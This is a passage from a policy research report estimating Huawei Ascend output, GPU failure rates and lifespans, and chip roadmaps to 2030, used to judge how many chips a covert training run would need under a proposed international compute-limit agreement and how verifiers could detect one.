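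But 19% is not unusual for a mixture-of-experts model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Nvidia B300s reached 21% of their 16-bit peak during pretraining, or 18% when the average includes slow periods after restarts. The 910C's 135 TFLOP/s is 57% of what Nvidia measured on H100s training Qwen3 235B, though the models and software differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a similar figure from DeepSeek's researchers, who put the 910C at 60% of an H100, but they were comparing the chips on running finished models. On this evidence, a covert run of a mixture-of-experts model needs about 1.8 times as many 910Cs as H100s, which is fewer than the table suggests for chips with immature software.

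The bigger software risk may be that the run fails altogether. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

Other projects have succeeded. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes models from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters that China Telecom and Huawei trained entirely on Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports post-training of all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Huawei now says that more than 40 models have been trained on Ascends from scratch. The chips can evidently train large models, but a team new to them should expect months of debugging, which estimates based on utilisation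 leave out. A state that also had smuggled Nvidia chips would probably use those first.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. It put Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips.

The estimate starts from memory, because the supply of HBM limits how many Ascends Huawei can finish. Epoch AI identified each source of memory and worked out how many chips it could supply:

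| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates how many more 910Cs Huawei could make after 2025 from its stockpile of HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16 GB stacks before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million GB. Production up to the end of 2025 (300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs) would have used about 122 million GB, allowing for the loss of one chip in five during packaging. The rest is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because HBM smuggled in 2025 would have been used in place of some of the stockpile.

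A 950 counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents based on its FP8 speed. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, which gives about 0.81. The total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

The total is more reliable than its parts. It agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 chips, so either the plan grew or one of the figures is wrong.

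The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative. For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI assumes that the memory maker CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Even so, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

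Memory should remain the main limit for another year or two. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei that year, down from 73 times in 2026, but its computing power per gigabyte would be 9 times Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. By 2028, the weakness of each chip would limit Huawei nearly as much as the number of chips.

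### The gap per chip up to 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. In 4-bit arithmetic, a Rubin delivers 35,000 TFLOP/s and a 950 delivers 2,000, and the ratio is the same in FP8.

The figure may already be too high for most of 2027. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's systems uses the 2025 roadmap, which put the 960 at the end of 2027, but Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of that year. If the 960DT delivers 4,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, Rubin's lead falls to about 9-fold. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the other version, the 960PR, has twice the expected FP4 speed. If that means twice the speed in the original roadmap, the 960PR would deliver 8,000 TFLOP/s and cut Rubin's lead to a little over 4-fold from the third quarter of 2027. These are announced plans,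 and Huawei may not ship large volumes at launch.

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The 950 has half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100, and the 970 would not come close to the 2024 B200 until 2028. The earlier launch of the 960DT hardly changes this, since that chip would match the H100's FP8 speed more than four years after the H100 shipped. But a 960PR with 8,000 TFLOP/s would nearly match the B200's FP4 speed within three years of the B200's release.

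Until 2030, Huawei has to get most of its gains from larger dies or more dies per package, because N+4 is only about 20% denser than N+3. It plans to stack layers of logic, starting with the Ascend 990 in 2030. Each extra layer makes cooling harder and lowers the share of chips that work.

### Large linked systems

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, and any chip can reach any other at full speed. By Xu's figures, the system delivers up to 300,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.7 times as much as a rack of 72 B200s. It has 49 TB of memory, three times what the training state of a trillion-parameter model requires. The links carry 0.4 TB per second per chip in each direction, less than half the B200's rate.

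Large multi-chip systems matter most for mixture-of-experts models. 杨 reports that Huawei's laboratory simulated a 100,000-chip cluster and found utilisation 2.75 times as high when the cluster was built from 4,000-chip systems instead of eight-chip servers. Huawei sells the larger systems, and no published measurement supports the simulated result.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 950DTs. One SuperPoD could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 35 days at 40% utilisation, or 71 days at 20%. Its actual speed will depend on how well the software keeps traffic local, because the network can't carry full-speed traffic between all the chips at once. Xu says the system covers 1,000 square metres. At 600 watts per chip, the whole site would draw 10 to 12 MW, so satellite analysts would have a good chance of noticing it.

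Huawei has scaled back the next system, the 960 version, from a planned 15,488 linked chips to 4,096. SETN's *中國輝達？* (2026) reports that analysts blame limited production capacity and HBM supply. It adds that Huawei cannot meet demand even within China and has little capacity to expand abroad, so for now the question of hidden Ascend stocks mainly concerns China.

### Tracing chips made at home

Outsiders could estimate roughly how many 910C chips Huawei could make because some of the parts came from foreign companies. A teardown found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, and Epoch AI could estimate production partly from foreign companies' sales. Those sales records did not prevent Huawei from obtaining about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024, despite US controls.

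Later Ascends will leave fewer such records. SMIC makes the 950's logic dies, and about two thirds of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate could use memory made in China. A verifier would depend on Chinese records and access to Chinese factories. Production would be easier to verify because nearly all Chinese HBM comes from two suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Inspectors at their plants and at SMIC could compare wafers with finished chips. They would need to track the 950PR's memory separately, because a count of HBM would miss half of the 2026 Ascends.

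Finished systems are already widely distributed. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 unnamed customers. At the speed reported in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, 25 systems with 384 910C chips each could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 90 days.

The MIRI draft's speed cap on unmonitored sites allows 31 Ascend 950DTs, which would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP in FP8 at 50% utilisation. The later memory limit allows only eight, which would take almost eight years.

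Huawei's small share of world output does little to prevent a single run. The 3,200 950DTs needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP are about 0.2% of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, or less than one day's production. Even at 20% utilisation, and counting only 950DTs with Chinese HBM, the run needs about ten days' output. Estimates made from outside the factories are too imprecise to reveal a diversion that small. The shortage of chips matters at the 10^27 FLOP limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal, because a 90-day run at 40% utilisation would take about 320,000 950DTs, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

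## How long a stock of older chips stays usable

A state that can't make or buy enough new accelerators may still have old ones. A100s first shipped in 2020, and a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 10,300 of them. A chip's useful life can end because it breaks, because it costs more to run than it earns, or because developers of leading models move on to faster chips, but only breakage would stop a state that ignores cost from using it.

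### Where the 9% failure rate comes from

The most common estimate of how often AI chips fail comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that run, on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped 466 times, and 419 of the stops were unplanned. Meta attributed 148 of the unplanned stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. The paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the unplanned stops, but 148 out of 419 is 35%, so either the count or the percentage must be wrong.

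Shilov turned these counts into an annual rate in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. The 220 GPU and memory faults over 54 days equal 1.34% of the chips, which scales to about 9% a year.

That calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip. But the chips in a training run work in step, so one error can halt the whole job even if the chip works again after a restart. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s that had 17 failure events in 55 days. Ten of them produced error codes from the chips, which by Shilov's method would mean that 13% of chips fail each year. The standard remedy for all of those codes, however, is to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. The cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use, and they would have run out in about ten days if each of the 17 events had permanently destroyed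 a server.

The same few servers can also cause many interruptions. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use.

A newer Meta run had a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions on about 32,000 GPUs, at a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, these figures imply a period of about 74 days. The 205 faults in HBM and GPU computation are therefore equivalent to about 3% of the GPUs per year. Another 122 faults involved devices on the servers' internal data links, some of them GPUs, and including all of these raises the rate to 5%. Meta had also been quick to remove malfunctioning chips, and the count would omit any removed before they stopped the job.

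Older chips may fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s, so a 9% annual failure rate for H100s would imply about 18% for A100s. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one to two GPU failures a week among the 384 GPUs that trained the BLOOM model, or 14% to 27% a year. That count may also include chips that recovered.

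### The claim that chips last one to three years

A much shorter estimate has circulated since October 2024. It comes from an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, quoted on X by an anonymous investor using the name Tech Fund. The architect said of heavily used chips, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Shilov reported the claim but warned that nobody had verified the source, and TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the claim on 31 October. A year later, Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* said that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years, but its only evidence for physical wear was the same architect's claim.

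Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the quotation to what looks like a paid interview for investors, a setting that rewards confident answers. The architect gave no failure statistics, so the claim is weak evidence no matter how many outlets repeat it.

Amazon's experience suggests a longer usable life. On 3 February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business AWS, said that AWS had never retired an A100 server, except for those that had failed. His statement doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that working A100s were still worth running more than five years after launch. The remark appears in Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), an AI-written news report. *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back against Elon Musk's space data centers plan* (Oreskovic, 2026) covers the same interview but doesn't include the remark.

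The best long-term data come from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 22% (4,220) failed during their recorded service, though some served for less than the full period. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, put the total running time of all Titan's GPUs at more than 100,000 years. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed, so the average failure rate was roughly 4% a year.

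*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a failure rate of 30% a year from the same machine, whose GPUs lasted "around 2.8 years before experiencing failures". But 30% a year over 100,000 GPU-years of running time would mean about 30,000 failures, seven times as many as Min and colleagues counted. The 2.8 years may be the average age of only the GPUs that failed.

Many of Titan's GPU failures came at around three and a half years, and Ostrouchov and colleagues found that reliability depended on how well the cooling removed heat. Goedecke reads their data as showing that, in the coolest part of the cabinets, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years and from 60% to 90% or more survived six, depending on their position. Titan's GPUs drew far less power than an H100, so their failure rate may not apply to newer chips.

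### What failures add to a run

If 9% of the working chips fail each year, 62% (0.91^5) are left after five years. The last column shows how long a 90-day run would take on the chips that survive five years of continuous use.

| Share failing each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 8 years | Length of a 90-day run after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 86% | 78% | 105 days |
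| 9% | 75% | 62% | 47% | 144 days |
| 18% | 55% | 37% | 20% | 243 days |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 6% | 535 days |

A state would have needed to start with 18,100 A100s to have 10,300 still working after six years of use at a 9% annual failure rate, or with 12,400 at a 3% rate.

Chips also fail during the run itself. If the run would take T₀ years with no failures, and the state replaces nothing, it takes

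**T = −ln(1 − k × T₀) / k**

where k = −ln(0.91), or about 0.094 per year. The next table assumes 40% utilisation for the runs of 10^25 FLOP and 50% for the 16-chip clusters.

| Stock and run | Days without failures | Days at 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,625 H100s in FP8, 10^25 FLOP | 90 | 91 |
| 16 H100s in FP8, 10^24 FLOP | 731 | 810 |
| 1,000 A100s in BF16, 10^25 FLOP | 927 | 1,060 |
| 16 A100s in BF16, 10^24 FLOP | 4,637 | never finishes |

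Chip failures barely slow a short run but add months to one of several years. Any run that would take more than 1/k, or 10.6 years, on an intact stock never finishes, because the chips fail before they can complete the work. The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters is therefore stronger for A100s than the earlier estimate of almost 13 years implies, provided the owner can't replace broken chips.

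Chips that slow down can delay a training run more than chips that fail, because the other chips have to wait for them. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large jobs had such stragglers, and those jobs took on average 35% longer. At that rate, a 90-day run would take about four months. Measured utilisation already includes some of this loss, so adding the full 35% would count part of it twice.

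If 9% of chips fail each year, keeping 1,625 H100s working takes about 38 spares for a 90-day run and about 770 for five years of continuous use. Lablup's cluster kept one spare server for every 20 in use. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a cluster with four spare servers for 60 in use and hardware problems almost every week. Such small reserves make sense if operators can repair most faults and return the servers to use. A state with undeclared chips would find it harder to get parts or replacements from the manufacturer.

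Storage probably slows the decline a good deal, since heat was so important in Titan's failures. If chips fail only while they are running, a stock that runs for three months a year loses about 2.3% a year at the 9% rate, leaving 89% after five years. A stock kept switched off until the run begins would lose almost nothing. However, none of these studies measured chips in storage. Titan's failures involved faulty resistors on the circuit boards, and such a defect might also develop in a stored chip. A verifier should still assume that stored chips work.

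### The dispute over depreciation

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years its owner expects to use it. According to theCUBE Research, the largest cloud companies had lengthened the depreciation period for their servers from three or four years to five or six by 2024. A longer period lowers the cost they report each year and raises their profits.

In October 2025 Kshirsagar argued that this roughly halved the reported cost of AI hardware. If Microsoft spent $40 billion a year on computing hardware, each year's purchases would cost about $13 billion annually if spread over three years, but $6.5 billion if spread over six. The investor Michael Burry estimated in November that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), the research firm Alpine Macro replied that better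 software had made A100s two to three times as fast as at launch, that older chips can still run finished models, and that Google was fully using chips seven to eight years old.

Rental prices give each side some support. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that H100 prices had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025, while A100s rented for $1.35, and concludes that these prices barely cover operating costs. That looks exaggerated for the A100, which draws about 1 kW including cooling and other overheads. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 10 cents an hour, though staff and buildings add to that. The paper's argument is stronger for sites with limited power, where an owner can earn more by using an old chip's electricity to run a new one.

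Fortune (2026) cites an analyst, Brightman, who calculates that an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year and loses $4,400 in its fourth, and concludes that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. That loss includes the chip's purchase price, so an owner who has already paid for the chip does better to keep it running as long as it earns more than its running costs. This would explain why AWS still rents out A100s. Garman gave another reason for the demand for older chips: some customers need high-precision arithmetic for scientific work, and newer chips have given up some of that capability for AI speed.

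Running costs are trivial for a covert run. Powering 10,300 A100s, which would draw an estimated 8.6 to 10 MW, for 90 days would take about $2 million of electricity at the same price. The bigger drawback of old chips is that a site drawing that much power is close to the size that satellite analysts can reliably find.

The dispute matters to a verifier mainly because the timing of replacement affects where old chips go. If cloud companies replace their chips after three years, large numbers will reach the second-hand market, where they are harder to track. If the companies keep them for six years or more, most will stay in data centres inspectors already know about.

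### When leading developers stop using a chip

Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of chip designs, the time from a design's release to the publication of the last leading model trained on it. A model counts as leading if it was among the ten largest by training FLOP when it came out. The researchers matched 149 such models to 14 chip designs. They left out any design that a leading developer had used in the previous seven months, since it might be used again.

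The median lifespan was 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5) for the five designs starting with Nvidia's V100 in 2017, and 2.6 years for the seven older designs. Five designs are a small sample. The true lifespans are slightly shorter, because publication often comes weeks or months after training ends.

These figures describe what the richest developers choose to buy. The ten largest training runs keep growing, so a chip can disappear from them while still working as well as before. When Epoch AI widened the study to all notable models, the longest lifespan rose to 6.5 years. A treaty limit stays fixed, so barring failures, 1,000 A100s take the same 927 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in 2026 as they did in 2020.

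Better algorithms also offset the loss of chips. If the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a stock that loses 9% of its chips over a year can then train a model of that ability 2.7 times as fast as it could at the start.

### Old chips under a production limit

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let its executive council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. Such limits would keep old chips useful for longer, because leading developers would have fewer new chips to switch to, rents for old ones would rise, and owners would have more reason to repair them.

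The limits are supposed to leave room for replacing ageing chips, so the parties would need a realistic estimate of how often chips fail. Scher and colleagues describe the life cycle of AI chips as "typically only a few years", which fits how soon companies replace chips better than how soon chips physically fail. Suppose the parties hold a million chips and allow 333,000 replacements a year because they expect chips to last three years. If only 9% fail each year, the working stock doubles in five years.

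Tying replacements to proven losses would avoid this. The draft agreement would help, because it counts broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until its technical body has certified their destruction. It also bars parties from destroying chips without supervision, and from salvaging or selling their parts without permission.

The rule is strict because reported failures are hard to check. If a party with 100,000 H100s reports that 9% broke in a year, inspectors can't tell from the published evidence whether the true figure was 3%. If it was, 6,000 of the chips reported broken still work, enough to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 24 days. Chips that did fail may also be repairable, as the resistor faults on Titan suggest, and their parts could keep others running.

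Undeclared chips have no destruction certificates, so a verifier has to estimate how many still work. The cautious choice is to assume the 3% annual failure rate from Meta's newer run. At that rate, 83% of the A100s sold in 2020 would still work after six years of constant use, and more would if their owner had kept them in storage.

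## Chip roadmaps to 2030 and the smallest stock that suffices

An agreement signed in 2026 would have to deal with chips that don't exist yet. Nvidia has named its next two generations, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. It hasn't published a speed for Feynman, and the speed it first gave for Rubin Ultra is probably out of date.

### Announced chips after Rubin

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in March 2025 as a package of four large dies, twice as many as Rubin has. Mujtaba (2025), in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra With Next-Gen Vera CPUs*, gives its 4-bit speed for running finished models as 100,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 50,000 for Rubin. For training, Nvidia promised 5 million TFLOP/s in FP8 for a rack of 144 chips (576 dies). That is about 35,000 per chip, double Rubin's 17,500, so the matching 4-bit training speed would be about 70,000.

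Nvidia repeated its four-die plan for Rubin Ultra in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). SemiAnalysis has since reported that Nvidia dropped the plan for a two-die design about half as fast, because four dies were too hard to manufacture. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* stresses that the report is unofficial. Epoch AI expects a 4-bit speed between one and two times Rubin's, with a central estimate of 38,000 TFLOP/s, 9% above Rubin's training speed.

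| Nvidia chip | Date | Peak FP4 for inference (TFLOP/s) | Peak FP4 for training (TFLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 2026 | 50,000 | 35,000 | 288 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, first plan | late 2027 | 100,000 | about 70,000 | 1,000 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, later reports | late 2027 | no figure | 35,000–70,000 | 192–256 GB in some test versions |
| Feynman | 2028 | no figure | no figure | custom HBM, no figure |

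Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, notes that the smaller test versions of Rubin Ultra have 11% to 33% less memory than Rubin. Rubin Ultra's power draw is also unsettled. The original 600 kW rack, described in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, works out at 4.2 kW per chip, including everything else in the rack. The version Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to have half the density, and Lockwood could not tell whether it was now a 300 kW rack.

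That rack may also be late. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the delay to a circuit board that is hard to build, and James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that Nvidia dropped its stopgap after customers objected. The delay would matter to companies that want 144 chips in one fast network, but it would hardly affect a covert run on a few hundred chips, which could use the existing 72-chip racks.

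Feynman will stack dies on top of each other. A Taiwanese newspaper, cited in HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Feynman GPUs May Use TSMC's Advanced A16 Chip Node*, reported that Nvidia would be the first customer for A16, TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI calculates that if Feynman has two A16 layers, it will fit more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of package, compared with about 224 million for Rubin's process. Feynman will also use custom memory, which lets Nvidia design the logic that controls the memory stacks, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*. Nvidia has given no power figure for the chip. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia still planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

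AMD's current flagship, the MI455X, is close to Rubin. AMD (2026) lists 40,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, 20,000 in FP8 and 432 GB of memory. The MI500 should follow in 2027 on a 2 nm process, according to TechRadar's *AMD says its Instinct MI500 AI Accelerator will come in 2027* (2026). ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) describes faster memory and networking for the MI500 but does not give its speed. For the MI600, it gives only an expected date of 2028.

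Google makes separate chips for training and for running models. Its training chip, the TPU 8t, reaches 12,600 TFLOP/s in FP4 and has 216 GB of memory, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026). Its FP4 speed is about a third of a Rubin's, but Google Cloud links 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one system.

### What earlier roadmaps delivered

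Nvidia delivered Rubin on time and met or exceeded the specifications it had promised. In March 2025 it announced a chip for the second half of 2026 with 50,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit inference, 288 GB of memory and, per rack, 1.2 million TFLOP/s in FP8 training. The released chip has the same 4-bit speed and memory capacity, and each rack reaches 1.26 million TFLOP/s in FP8 training. Memory bandwidth is 19 to 22 terabytes per second, compared with the promised 13.

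Only the rack's name caused confusion. Nvidia called the rack NVL144 in 2025, when it counted dies, and NVL72 in 2026, when it counted chips. A verifier who took the "576" in the original Rubin Ultra rack's name as a number of chips would overestimate the chip count fourfold.

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra more than two years before its planned release, and if the reports are right, the chip will have about half the promised speed and at most a quarter of the promised memory. One success and one probable miss are too few to establish a track record. Still, it would be unwise to plan inspections around a vendor's figures for a chip two years away, and there are no figures for 2030.

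### Chips for a 90-day run up to 2030

The projection starts from about 300 Rubin chips, the middle of the earlier estimate of 270 to 340 for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. That estimate used measured speeds and allowed for failures.

The low case assumes that chips get 36% faster each year, Epoch AI's long-run trend, and that the number format stays at 4 bits. Chips are 1.36² = 1.85 times as fast in 2028 and 1.36⁴ = 3.42 times as fast in 2030, and the number of chips needed falls by the same factors.

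Nvidia's roadmap lists no speed for Feynman, so the high case assumes that each new architecture, arriving every two years, repeats the 3.5-fold rise in peak 4-bit speed from the rack version of the B200 to Rubin. That is growth of 87% a year, a little less than the doubling in one year that Nvidia first planned for Rubin Ultra. Peak speeds are then 3.5 times Rubin's in 2028 and 12.25 times in 2030. Both cases assume that later chips achieve the same share of their peak speed as Rubin.

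| Run (FLOP) | 2026 | 2028, low | 2028, high | 2030, low | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 300 | 162 | 86 | 88 | 25 |
| 10^26 | 3,000 | 1,620 | 860 | 880 | 245 |
| 10^27 | 30,000 | 16,200 | 8,600 | 8,800 | 2,450 |

The low case is probably more accurate. In real training of a large dense model, the estimated gain from the B200 rack to Rubin was 1.9- to 2.4-fold in two years, not 3.5-fold. The low case assumes 1.85-fold. Even that could be too fast for 2027, when a Rubin Ultra at Epoch AI's central estimate would barely improve on Rubin, and Feynman would have to make up the difference.

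Memory would start to matter at the bottom right of the table. A dense model suited to 10^25 FLOP has 4.6 TB of training state. Twenty-five chips hold 6.4 TB if each has 256 GB, which leaves little room for activations, and only 4.8 TB if each has 192 GB.

### Why shorter formats may stop helping

Much of the rise in peak speed up to 2026 came from using number formats with fewer bits, and these formats can't get much shorter. A 4-bit number has 16 codes, and a 2-bit number has only four. Block scale factors already bring NVFP4 to 4.5 bits per number, so a 2-bit format with the same factors would take 2.5 bits and cut memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The FP4 multipliers are already tiny, while the adders that sum their products still work in 32 bits.

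The speedup from each halving of precision was shrinking before FP4 arrived. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that, compared with their own 32-bit speeds, chips were on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. Going from 16 bits to 8 thus raised speed by a factor of 1.6, and going from 8 to 4 raised it by 1.4. These averages cover different sets of chips, and Rubin's gain is larger on paper.

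The parts of a model that need higher precision would limit the gain further. Suppose 16% of the matrix work on a Rubin stays in FP8 and a 2-bit format doubles the speed of the rest. All the matrix work together then runs 1.6 times as fast. If the 16% stays in BF16, the gain is only 1.2-fold. Developers would also first need a 2-bit recipe that trains a good model, and 4-bit training already loses some accuracy. NVFP4 is the only number format that Tom's Hardware mentions in Nvidia's plans for 2028.

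Without another short number format, later chips can get faster only through more silicon, denser transistors and higher power. This is the main reason to doubt the high case for 2030, which assumes that the gain from the B200 to Rubin will be repeated. At 16 bits, that gain was only 1.6-fold. Designers could widen the matrix units for short numbers again, but Rubin's are already hard to use fully.

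### Three targets that move differently

The stocks projected so far assume a training run with a fixed number of FLOP. A state might instead want a model with a certain level of ability, or one that keeps up with the best models in the world.

The stock of chips needed for a fixed capability shrinks faster than the stock needed for a fixed FLOP threshold, because the FLOP needed for that capability also falls each year. The MIRI draft assumes it falls by a factor of three annually. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the requirement halves every six to eight months. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli finds that most measurements fall between a factor of 2.5 and 3.5 a year, but personally guesses 6.3.

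Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least computation any model has used to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year. That is the most relevant measure for a state copying what others have done, but the average depends on subjective weights for the different scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data, so a covert project that couldn't get that data might gain less than the figures imply.

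Matching the unrestricted frontier, by contrast, takes more chips every year, because the computation used in its training runs grows much faster than chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, finds that computation in leading language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

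The table shows how many current chips each target needs for a 90-day run. Each range spans the high and low hardware cases. The table uses the threefold rate for algorithms and starts the frontier at Grok 4's size in 2026. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so the figures in the last row are probably too low.

| Target | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: 10^25 FLOP | 300 | 86–162 | 25–88 |
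| Fixed capability: what 10^25 FLOP achieves in 2026 | 300 | 10–18 | 2–3 |
| Unrestricted frontier, growing fivefold a year | 15,000 | 107,000–203,000 | 0.8–2.7 million |

By 2030, training to the fixed capability would take only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. One chip would be about fast enough, but memory requirements raise the minimum to two or three. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, two chips would be enough by 2028. No verification scheme could find a stock that small, so a FLOP limit can keep a given capability out of reach for only a few years unless the agreement also slows research.

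The frontier row extrapolates past growth, which probably won't continue to 2030. The 2030 run would need as much computing power as 9.4 million Rubins, or 83 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia's entire output in 2028 to be just under 100 million H100-equivalents. Part of the past growth also came from longer runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year and should reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around 2027. A nine-month run would need a third of the chips in the table.

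Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the top developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Once their share stops rising, they would grow about as fast as chip production, and the capacity of newly sold chips is rising 2.5-fold a year. Even at that rate, matching the frontier in 2030 would take 48,000 to 171,000 chips. A stock that size would be harder for a state to assemble than a few hundred chips, and running it would be a large industrial project.

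### What a production halt or cap would change

If factories stopped making AI chips at the end of 2026 and Rubin remained the fastest chip, the smallest stock sufficient for a 10^25 FLOP run would stay near 300 Rubins instead of falling to between 25 and 88 chips by 2030. Better software could still lower that number. If Rubins came to sustain 40% of their 4-bit peak after losses to failures, 92 would be enough. Wear would slowly increase the number of chips a state needs at the start. At 3% to 9% failures a year, it would need 340 to 440 Rubins to have 300 left after four years of constant use.

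| Target | Chips in 2030, no halt | Halt at end of 2026 | Halt at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: 10^25 FLOP | 25–88 | 300 | 86–162 |
| Fixed capability: what 10^25 FLOP achieves in 2026 | 2–3 | 4 | 2–3 |

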